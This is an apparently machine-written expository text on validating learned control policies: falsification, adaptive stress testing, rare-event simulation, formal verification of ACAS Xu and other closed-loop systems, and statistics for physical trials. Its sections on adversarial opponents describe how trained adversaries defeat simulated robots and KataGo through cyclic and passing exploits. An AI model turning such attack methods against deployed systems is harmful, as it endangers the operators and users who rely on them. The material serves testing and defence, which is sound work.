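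In ordinary use, a policy's failure more often comes from a series of events. For example, a gust pushes the car sideways, the car ahead brakes, and a lorry blocks the lane that the policy would have moved into. Engineers call such events outside the policy's control *disturbances*. The policy reacts to each one, so the effect of a disturbance depends on everything that came before it. A search therefore has to choose a whole sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences is enormous. In one experiment in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a program controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and chose among 33 manoeuvres for each, every tenth of a second, which gives more than a trillion combinations at each step.

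The sequence also has to be plausible as a whole. If strong gusts are independent and have a 10% chance at each step, one gust is unremarkable, but twenty in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals for a search. Falsification is used to find any sequence that makes the system fail, adaptive stress testing to find the most likely one, and rare-event simulation to estimate the total probability of failure.

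### Falsification

*Falsification* treats the search as an optimisation problem. The auditor defines a safety margin, such as the smallest distance between the lane-keeping car's wheels and the edge of its lane at any point in the run. The margin is negative if a wheel crosses the edge. A program then works as follows:

1. It proposes a sequence of gusts.
2. It simulates the run and records the margin.
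3. It changes the sequence, favouring changes that reduce the margin.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negative or the computing budget runs out.

The margin makes safe runs useful for guiding the search. If a gust at three seconds leaves a margin of 60 centimetres and a gust at five seconds leaves 20, the program can concentrate on gusts near five seconds. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for both runs. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists several ways to choose the next sequence, including genetic algorithms, tree search, reinforcement learning and surrogate models, which approximate the full simulation with less computation. The program needs only the results of runs, so it can test a neural network without analysing its weights.

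A poorly chosen margin can misdirect the search. If the margin is the distance to the nearest object, a car that safely passes parked vehicles at 30 centimetres will have a small margin on every street with parked cars. The program may use up its search budget on those streets and never try the junction where the policy overlooks pedestrians. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification also tends to converge on a single failure. An auditor who finds one fault may therefore miss others.

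Another problem is that the smallest margin often comes from the most extreme disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search can nearly always produce a crash this way, but no policy could have avoided it.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one. The tested policy stays fixed, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose the disturbances. It receives three kinds of reward:

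- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose;
- at the end of a run that fails, a large fixed bonus;
- at the end of a run that does not fail, a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed failure.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. With a large enough bonus, the agent therefore learns to cause a failure first and then to find a likelier way to cause it. Suppose again that a strong gust has a 10% chance at each of 50 steps. The logarithms add up to about −16 for a particular sequence with five gusts and about −49 for one with twenty. If both sequences push the car out of its lane, the agent learns to produce the five-gust sequence, which is about 200 trillion times as likely.

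Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. The method treats any system as a black box, so it could be used even though ACAS X is not a neural network. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The software did not expose its internal state, so the agent worked by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. Using the same seeds again replayed a failure exactly.

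Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found a near collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found a near collision from 25 of 100 starting positions. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

The 18% is not an estimate of risk, because the starting positions were likely to bring the aircraft close together and the agent then chose the pilots' behaviour to cause a collision. In two large sets of randomly simulated encounters that the paper cites, the rates with ACAS X were about 2 and 4 in 10,000.

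Many of the failures were also less realistic than the pilot model implied. In some, a pilot briefly manoeuvred against the instruction before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. The simulator left out the earlier traffic alert that real pilots would have received, so Lee and colleagues judged such manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted.

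A failure involving three aircraft was more important. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same instruction, so they stayed at similar heights as they converged. The ACAS X team already knew that coordinating in pairs could cause this and was working on the problem.

The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side, and rewarded the agent for making one fail while the other stayed safe. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and, when they reversed the search, 39 that occurred only with TCAS. An auditor could use the same approach to find faults that a policy update introduced, even if the update improves average performance.

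*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where random simulation found none. Earlier tests of such methods had mostly used simple driving rules. The study also looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, which can help engineers find a cause.

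### Rare-event simulation

*Rare-event simulation* produces examples of failures and estimates how often they happen. It uses importance sampling, the weighting method for logged data, but here the auditor leaves the policy unchanged and makes the simulated traffic more dangerous than real traffic. Each run's weight is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. The auditor can calculate both probabilities from the traffic model.

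O'Kelly and colleagues chose the altered traffic with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Simulate a few thousand runs, starting with ordinary traffic.
2. Select the most dangerous runs, for example the 1% that came closest in time to a collision.
3. Shift the traffic distribution towards the positions, speeds and driving styles in those runs.
4. Repeat these steps, then draw a final sample and calculate the weighted failure rate.

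One study tested two driving policies among five other vehicles on a simulated stretch of California motorway. Models trained on recordings of real traffic controlled the other vehicles. The study's search method learned to box in the tested car and to make the vehicles behind it 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation.

This speed-up doesn't count the runs used to learn the altered traffic. For the policy that drove without a camera, learning took 500,000 runs and the final estimate took another 100,000. At the strictest definition of danger, the standard error was 8.9 per million. The usual formula gives about 4.5 per million for 600,000 ordinary runs, so random testing would have been more precise for the same number of runs. For the camera-based policy, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the method was still more efficient than random testing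 when those were counted.

Feng and colleagues achieved much larger gains. In their simulations, the surrounding vehicles behave normally nearly all the time, and a neural network controls when one of them makes a dangerous move. Most moments of a drive carry no crash risk, so the network can learn nothing about crashes from them. Removing these moments cut more than 99% of the steps from the training data and let the network learn from the rest. In the resulting traffic, about one 400-metre drive in 310 ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. The weighted crash rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic.

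The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
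| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the track tests, a real car drove among simulated vehicles that the researchers added to its sensor data. These figures don't count training runs either. However, Feng and colleagues reused the altered traffic from the 400-metre test for a second driving system without retraining, and still reduced the testing needed by a factor of about a thousand.

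The estimated crash rates cover only the dangers included in the simulation. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their probability estimate is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, although an inaccurate model can still help find dangerous situations.

### Failures that the altered traffic makes rarer

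Importance sampling can give a seriously wrong estimate if the altered distribution neglects one kind of failure. Suppose a car crashes in one run in a million because another vehicle cuts in, and equally often because a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The auditor tests it in altered traffic where vehicles cut in much more often but the pedestrian crash is a thousand times rarer. In 100,000 runs, there is only a one in 10,000 chance of seeing the pedestrian crash. The estimated crash rate will therefore almost always be about one in a million, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If the pedestrian crash does appear, its weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to about one in a hundred. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, even though nearly every individual audit would be wrong.

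*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a 2026 paper on language models, describes the same problem. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, the paper samples from a distribution in which such answers are more common. The estimate becomes unstable if that distribution gives too little probability to some of the harmful answers the original model could produce.

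Recent driving studies have found that diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples that resemble their training data, can miss some kinds of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), researchers first trained one model to generate crashes at a junction with vehicles approaching from four directions. Crashes with vehicles from the north were much more common, so they came to dominate the training data, and the model overlooked other kinds. The researchers had to train a separate model for each direction. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that up to 21% of the sensor-noise sequences from its models caused a crash, but the models missed some unusual trajectories that random simulation had found.

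The danger score matters as much here as in falsification. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses a method that multiplies each sequence's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The paper proves that this makes failures more common only if they tend to score higher than safe runs. A score based on closeness to parked cars could therefore make the important failures rarer in the sample.

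### Opponents trained to win

Some policies share their environment with other agents, and an auditor can train one of those agents to defeat the policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned two-player games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. They kept the victim's policy fixed, and the adversary could affect what the victim observed only by moving its own body. Each adversary trained for less than 3% as many steps as its victim had.

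In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw. The same change made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker.

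The adversary had learned which unfamiliar positions made the runner fail. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, although the runner had not trained against them either. A few odd test cases chosen by hand would probably not have revealed the positions that worked. The attack was much less successful in a sumo game between four-legged robots, where the adversary had fewer joints with which to influence the victim's observations.

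Retraining the runner against the adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original had, but by the more ordinary method of tripping the runner.

Gleave argued in MIT Technology Review that researchers do not test reinforcement-learning policies thoroughly enough. They test an image classifier on images not used in training, but they typically train and test a policy in the same environment. Good results may then be weak evidence of how the policy will perform in new situations. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because a classifier's test images usually come from the same distribution as its training images, and some driving studies test policies in a town and weather absent from training. But a policy trained against copies of itself may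 never have faced an opponent with a different style, however many games it has played.

### Superhuman Go programs

The runners in Gleave's study were not especially capable, so their weakness might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

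The first adversary exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games against the network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary that gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

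This *cyclic* attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Much deeper search therefore reduced the weakness but did not remove it. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

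Go suits this kind of audit because a program can reproduce its rules exactly. There is no sim-to-real gap, so a real opponent could legally play any winning sequence the audit finds. Ordinary use can miss such failures. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with the defender's visits in brackets where the papers state them.

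| Defence | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 96% (4,096) |
| Training on cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| The same training, to December 2023 | 0% | 91% (512); 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% (512); 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The 91% came from a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. All the other new attacks on Tseng's three defences were variations on the cyclic one. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the networks did not generalise from one to another.

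The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. Against KataGo's May 2024 network, Tseng and colleagues reached 56% at 65,536 visits, well below the rate against the original. An auditor can therefore report how much computing a successful attack required as a rough measure of robustness. But every defence in the table would have passed a test against known attacks, so the auditor has to run a new search against each new version.

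### What a search can prove

A single realistic failure disproves the claim that a policy never fails in the tested conditions, no matter how many safe runs came before it. To check that a failure is realistic, an auditor can compare each disturbance with recorded data, confirm that the whole sequence is plausible, and reproduce it outside the simulator where that is safe. The auditor can also check whether a competent driver or pilot could have avoided the outcome, because a failure that nobody could have avoided is weak evidence of a flaw in the policy.

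One failure does not show how often the policy will fail. KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to beat it, but an ordinary opponent would almost never play that way. The failure rate in normal traffic is usually more important for a car, but a rare weakness may matter more in a system that people have reason to attack, such as a trading program, because an attacker can use it repeatedly.

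A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. For the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which Lee and colleagues found no near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Three of Tseng and colleagues' nine attackers did poorly. A later attacker beat the same defenders, so the researchers concluded that those three had got stuck in training. More computing may make an auditor more confident, but falsification and adaptive stress testing provide no formula for calculating an upper limit on the failure rate from the amount of computing used.

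A search can support an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary traffic if the auditor knows how the search samples. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of using ordinary traffic and a 90% chance of drawing from a fixed distribution of more dangerous traffic. If 3 million independent runs contain no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate in this mixture is below one in a million. Ordinary traffic makes up a tenth of the mixture, so its failure rate is at most ten times the mixture's, which puts it below one in 100,000 with the same confidence. Using ordinary traffic for all 3 million runs would have given a limit ten times lower.

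When failures appear, the mixture also keeps each run's weight from exceeding 10, so a neglected kind of crash cannot suddenly dominate the estimate. This limit holds if the auditor chooses between the two kinds of traffic once per run. If the auditor chooses again at every step, the weights from each step multiply and can again become very large. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops estimates of this kind with error guarantees for a finite number of runs. As in any simulated test, these guarantees cover only sampling error.

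## Formal verification of the whole loop

Searches and simulations test a finite number of runs, so they can miss a failure. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every starting state and disturbance in a chosen set. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the policy and its surroundings, so an auditor also has to judge how well that model describes the real system.

Many proofs about neural networks concern a single output. One such proof might show that a driving network always brakes when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead. This is an open-loop property, and the car can still hit the obstacle when it holds, because the network may brake too gently or the car may be going too fast to stop in 20 metres. A proof that the car never hits an obstacle has to include how the car moves and what the network does at every later step.

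### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach. For a learned policy, it works as follows:

1. The auditor encloses all the permitted starting states in a simple shape, such as an interval or a box.
2. A program calculates upper and lower limits on the network's actions over the whole shape.
3. The program applies those actions and any permitted disturbance to the equations of motion, and encloses all the possible next states in a new shape.
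4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the end of the chosen horizon.
5. It checks whether any of the shapes overlaps the set of unsafe states.

If there is no overlap, no run from those starting states can become unsafe within the horizon.

For step 2, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that encloses each part of the network between straight lines. Many networks use units that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If such a unit's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and the line 0.75x + 0.75. The tool combines these lines from layer to layer to get limits on the final action.

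For the lane-keeping car, let x be its distance in centimetres to the right of the lane's centre. Suppose the network moves the car a tenth of this distance back toward the centre at each step, and wind and bumps can move it up to half a centimetre either way. The next x is then 0.9x plus the disturbance. If the car starts within 10 centimetres of the centre, the interval of possible x values is at first 20 centimetres wide, and each step multiplies the width by 0.9 and adds 1 centimetre.

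In general, if each step multiplies the width by a and adds b, a starting width w₀ grows or shrinks over T steps to

w_T = a^T × w₀ + b × (a^T − 1)/(a − 1)

At a = 0.9, the first term shrinks towards zero and the width settles at b/(1 − a), which is ten times the added error, or 10 centimetres. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, can move 85 centimetres either way before it crosses a line, so this car never leaves its lane.

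At a = 1.1, the initial width alone grows about 117-fold in 50 steps, from 20 centimetres to 23.5 metres. The added errors contribute another 11.6 metres. After 19 steps, or about two seconds, the interval is already wider than the car's room for movement.

### False alarms

A growth factor above 1 may be real, since a policy can amplify its own small deviations, as in the exponential error of imitation learning. It can also come from the calculation alone, for example when the program treats the car's position and the network's correction as two separate ranges. If the position lies between −10 and 10 centimetres and the correction between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −11 and 11. The calculated range becomes 1.1 times as wide, although the real car's deviations shrink to 0.9 times their size.

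The program has ignored the link between position and action. A car 10 centimetres to the right always moves left, so it can never reach 11 centimetres. But after 19 steps the calculated interval extends beyond the lane, and the analysis raises a false alarm about a safe car. An overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe set therefore does not show that the system is unsafe, and *Closing the Loop: Branch-and-Bound for Scalable Verification of Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats it as inconclusive.

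The choice of shape can cause the same problem. If the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. A program that turns the previous box and draws a new upright box around it at every step would enlarge the sides 32-fold in ten steps, while the true square stays the same size. Engineers call this *wrapping error*. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early closed-loop tools frequently produced very loose enclosures.

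One remedy is to write the action as a formula in x, which keeps the link between position and action. The program can then simplify x − 0.1x to 0.9x before calculating any limits. Another remedy is to split the starting interval into pieces. With ten pieces of 2 centimetres each, the separate-ranges method gives a next position between −9.2 and 9.2 centimetres, before disturbances, which is close to the true limit of 9. But splitting each of 12 state variables into ten pieces produces a trillion combinations, so practical tools split only where it helps most.

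### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that researchers examined with adaptive stress testing. Its developers stored the best advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then chooses "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

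*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of single decisions by these networks. Each network has 300 units that either pass on their input or output zero, which gives up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90. The program searches for an input that breaks the property, and proves the property if it shows that none exists. It fixes the state of a unit only when it has to, and fixing about 10% of the units often determined the rest.

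Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in two types of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. The proofs took about eight hours for one type and three and a half for the other. Checking a property about distant, slower intruders took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The program also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table. Katz and colleagues warn that they cannot fully guarantee the results because the program rounds numbers as it calculates.

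None of these results shows that the aircraft avoid each other. A network that always turns when an intruder is ahead may turn too late or in the wrong direction, or may reverse its advice a few seconds later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They worked backwards from the collision:

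1. They divided all the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same height, into 1.27 million small sets.
2. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks at each grid point, and kept the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision.
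4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until no states remained, which rules out that collision, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, which is a permitted starting position.

Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favour the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least pass under these conditions, but the analysis usually found a near collision in less than a minute. Because rounding slightly changes the system, they replayed the encounters on the original networks, and near collisions occurred there too.

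In one encounter, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast. The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. The single-decision proofs could not reveal either failure, because both depend on how far the aircraft travels between decisions.

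Random simulation rarely found such cases. An average of 17 in 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. In those encounters, the avoiding aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a simulated failure, but the backward analysis found a failure at 964 feet per second. Regulators often compare the number of simulated near collisions with and without a system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

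They did prove safety for part of the speed range. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), the version with rounded inputs has no near collisions under their assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It doesn't apply to the original networks, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft.

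With rounding, the analysis only has to run the network on a finite list of inputs, whatever the network's size or design, but the list grows very quickly with the number of input variables. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also analyses policies that take one fixed action within each cell of a grid, and uses failed proofs to work out how to repair them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis from the starting states with backward analysis to handle harder problems than forward analysis can alone.

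### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps. A *barrier certificate* can cover runs of any length without following them through time. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and, in its simplest form, meets three conditions for some limit δ:

- B is at most δ in every starting state.
- B is greater than δ in every unsafe state.
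- If B is at most δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

The first and third conditions keep B at or below δ forever, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the lane-keeping car, B can be the distance from the centre and δ can be 10 centimetres. A single calculation then replaces the sequence of intervals. If the car is within 10 centimetres of the centre, the network brings it within 9 and the disturbance adds at most 0.5, so the car is still within 10.

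A *Lyapunov certificate* shows that a system settles at a target state. It is a function V that is zero at that state, is positive everywhere else and decreases at every step. Without disturbances, V = x² works for the car, because each step multiplies it by 0.81. The car therefore returns to the centre from any starting position for which the rule 0.9x holds. With disturbances, the car only comes close to the centre, so the requirement that V decrease at every step fails near the centre.

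A real car also has a heading and a speed, and a car 5 centimetres from the centre is unsafe if it is pointing at the kerb. The certificate has to take all of these into account, which makes a suitable function hard to find. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. As Li and colleagues explain, a verifier then looks for states that violate the conditions, calculates limits on the rest, and splits any region where the limits are too loose. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. An attempt can also fail because the certificate was badly chosen, even though the policy is safe.

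A certificate reduces a claim about endless runs to a claim about single steps, so proving the right property of each decision can establish that the whole loop is safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for the networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Earlier work had proved that an aircraft stays safe if its advice always comes from a certain permitted set. The study checked whether the networks ever give advice outside that set. For level flight, it proved two of them safe in about 20 minutes each. It also found a case in which a network's advice switched directly from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute to descending at the same rate.

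In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified much larger systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a road network with 1,000. Their method applies to *monotone* systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In such a system, extreme cases set limits for everything between them, so the program has far less to check. The one-variable model of the lane-keeping car is monotone, but a model that also includes the car's heading is not, because a car further to the right turns further to the left. Alavi and colleagues note that a larger monotone system can represent any system, but the large systems they certified were already monotone. They treat the equations of motion as unknown and query a simulator instead, so the certificate is only as accurate as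 the simulator.

### The size of systems that tools can verify

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for neural networks in closed loop. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table shows a selection.

| Task | State variables | Time covered (decisions) | Tools that proved it | Solving time |
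|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | 4 | 0.1 to 3 s |
| Steering a simple vehicle to a target | 4 | 10 s (50) | 3 | 7 to 11 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s (20) | 2 | 1 and 14 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2 | 2 and 7 min |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 4 | 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s (50) | 2 | 33 s and 58 min |
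| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s (500) | 1, in part | 4 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | 0 | – |

The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs. The docking network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 67,000 weights, compared with 900,000 parameters in the smallest driving model in Waymo's scaling study. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, though one tool became several times faster on some tasks.

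An auditor should check which starting states a proof covers. The tool that solved the pole-balancing task needed the range of each of the four starting values cut to 40% of the original, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. Another tool failed on the quadrotor with the original set but succeeded when each of the six uncertain starting values was limited to a hundredth of its range, which leaves one trillionth of the set.

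In the docking task, a spacecraft has to keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs look stable, but the calculated enclosure grows so fast that the tools cannot prove anything about the full range of starting states. One tool succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. The obstacle-avoiding robot has two networks of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of possible states. The tool CORA took nearly seven minutes to verify the first and about two seconds for the second.

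Better algorithms also help. Akinwande and colleagues built a tool that keeps the links between steps and splits the set at intermediate steps as well as at the start. On versions of the 2025 benchmarks with discrete time steps, it produced results for 10 of 12 cases, more than any of the five other tools they tried. On the simple steering task, it took 79 seconds, while an older tool took four and a half hours and CORA took 13 seconds. Akinwande's tool failed on the quadrotor and the docking task.

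### What a proof assumes

The cruise-control proof covers a narrow situation. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away, travelling slightly faster than the following car, and then slows at up to 2 m/s². The proof shows that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. It does not cover emergency stops, vehicles that cut in, or anything after those five seconds.

Assumptions about timing can change the result of verification. In a task of steadying a single pendulum, three tools proved that a network which updates its action every 0.05 seconds succeeds, while a fourth treated the network as acting continuously and found a failure. Bak and Tran checked for near collisions between aircraft only once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. They note that existing methods could extend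 their analysis to the time between checks.

An auditor can test some assumptions by measurement. The lane-keeping proof assumes that wind and bumps never move the car more than half a centimetre in a step. If testers measure a movement of 2 centimetres on the road that the steering does not explain, the proof no longer applies as it stands. The car may still be safe, because the same calculation with disturbances of up to 2 centimetres gives a maximum distance of 20 centimetres from the centre.

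### Camera images and human behaviour

The aircraft networks receive a few numbers with physical meanings, so an auditor can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles. A camera image has thousands of pixel values, and no simple formula describes all the images that show a pedestrian. For a closed-loop proof, the auditor also needs to know which images the camera could produce at each position of the car, in any light and weather. *VISION-SLS* (2026) explains that methods with guarantees mainly work for simple systems with few variables, while learned policies that use images are hard to certify.

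Researchers have tried replacing the camera with a neural network that generates an image from the car's position, because verification tools can analyse a network. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) used this approach for an emergency-braking system and combined several steps of the loop into one large network to keep the enclosures tight. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that the images themselves often made an enclosure loose, because a wide range of positions produces a wide range of pixel values and so loose limits on the action. The study therefore chooses where to split the set by the effect on the network's actions. In both cases, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

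People are also hard to model. As with falsification, no policy is safe if other drivers can do anything physically possible, but a proof that assumes they drive carefully leaves out the behaviour that causes many accidents. The auditor has to choose a limit in between, such as the hardest braking or the slowest reaction to allow for, and mathematics cannot determine where it should be.

In an ARCH-COMP task based on the climb-and-descend networks, the pilot can respond to each instruction with any acceleration in a range, and the safety result depends on which one the pilot chooses. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved safety if the pilot always chooses the middle of the range. Using the same network and equations of motion, two of them also tested a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder,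 and both found a near collision. Each proof covers only a pilot who follows one fixed rule, although the original task was to check every possible sequence of responses.

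## Physical trials and fleet records

Simulations and proofs rely on a model of the policy's surroundings. A physical trial runs the policy in the real world, so there is no sim-to-real gap. But physical trials are slow and can be dangerous, so auditors usually have few of them, and a few trials are compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

### What a few rollouts can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in nine of ten rollouts. The usual formula gives a margin of 19 percentage points either way, and so an impossible upper limit of 109%, because it works badly for small samples with rates near 0 or 1. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. It contains every true success rate p for which

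|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

The interval for the success rate runs from about 60% to 98%, so the robot could fail anywhere from one time in fifty to two times in five. With 90 successes in 100 rollouts, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%.

Comparing two policies takes even more rollouts. If both succeed 75% of the time, their success counts in ten rollouts each will differ by three or more about 19% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 70% and 80%, an auditor needs about 290 rollouts of each policy. At three minutes per rollout, including scene resets, those 580 rollouts take 29 hours.

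Runs without any failure also leave an upper limit. A policy that fails with probability p completes n independent runs without failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the auditor cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A policy that succeeds a hundred times in a row could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 3%. The approximation is rough for ten successes in a row, where the exact limit is 26%.

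### Miles without a death

The same calculation works for miles. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when m is about 3/r. A 2016 analysis by the research organisation RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 / 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the US rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years.

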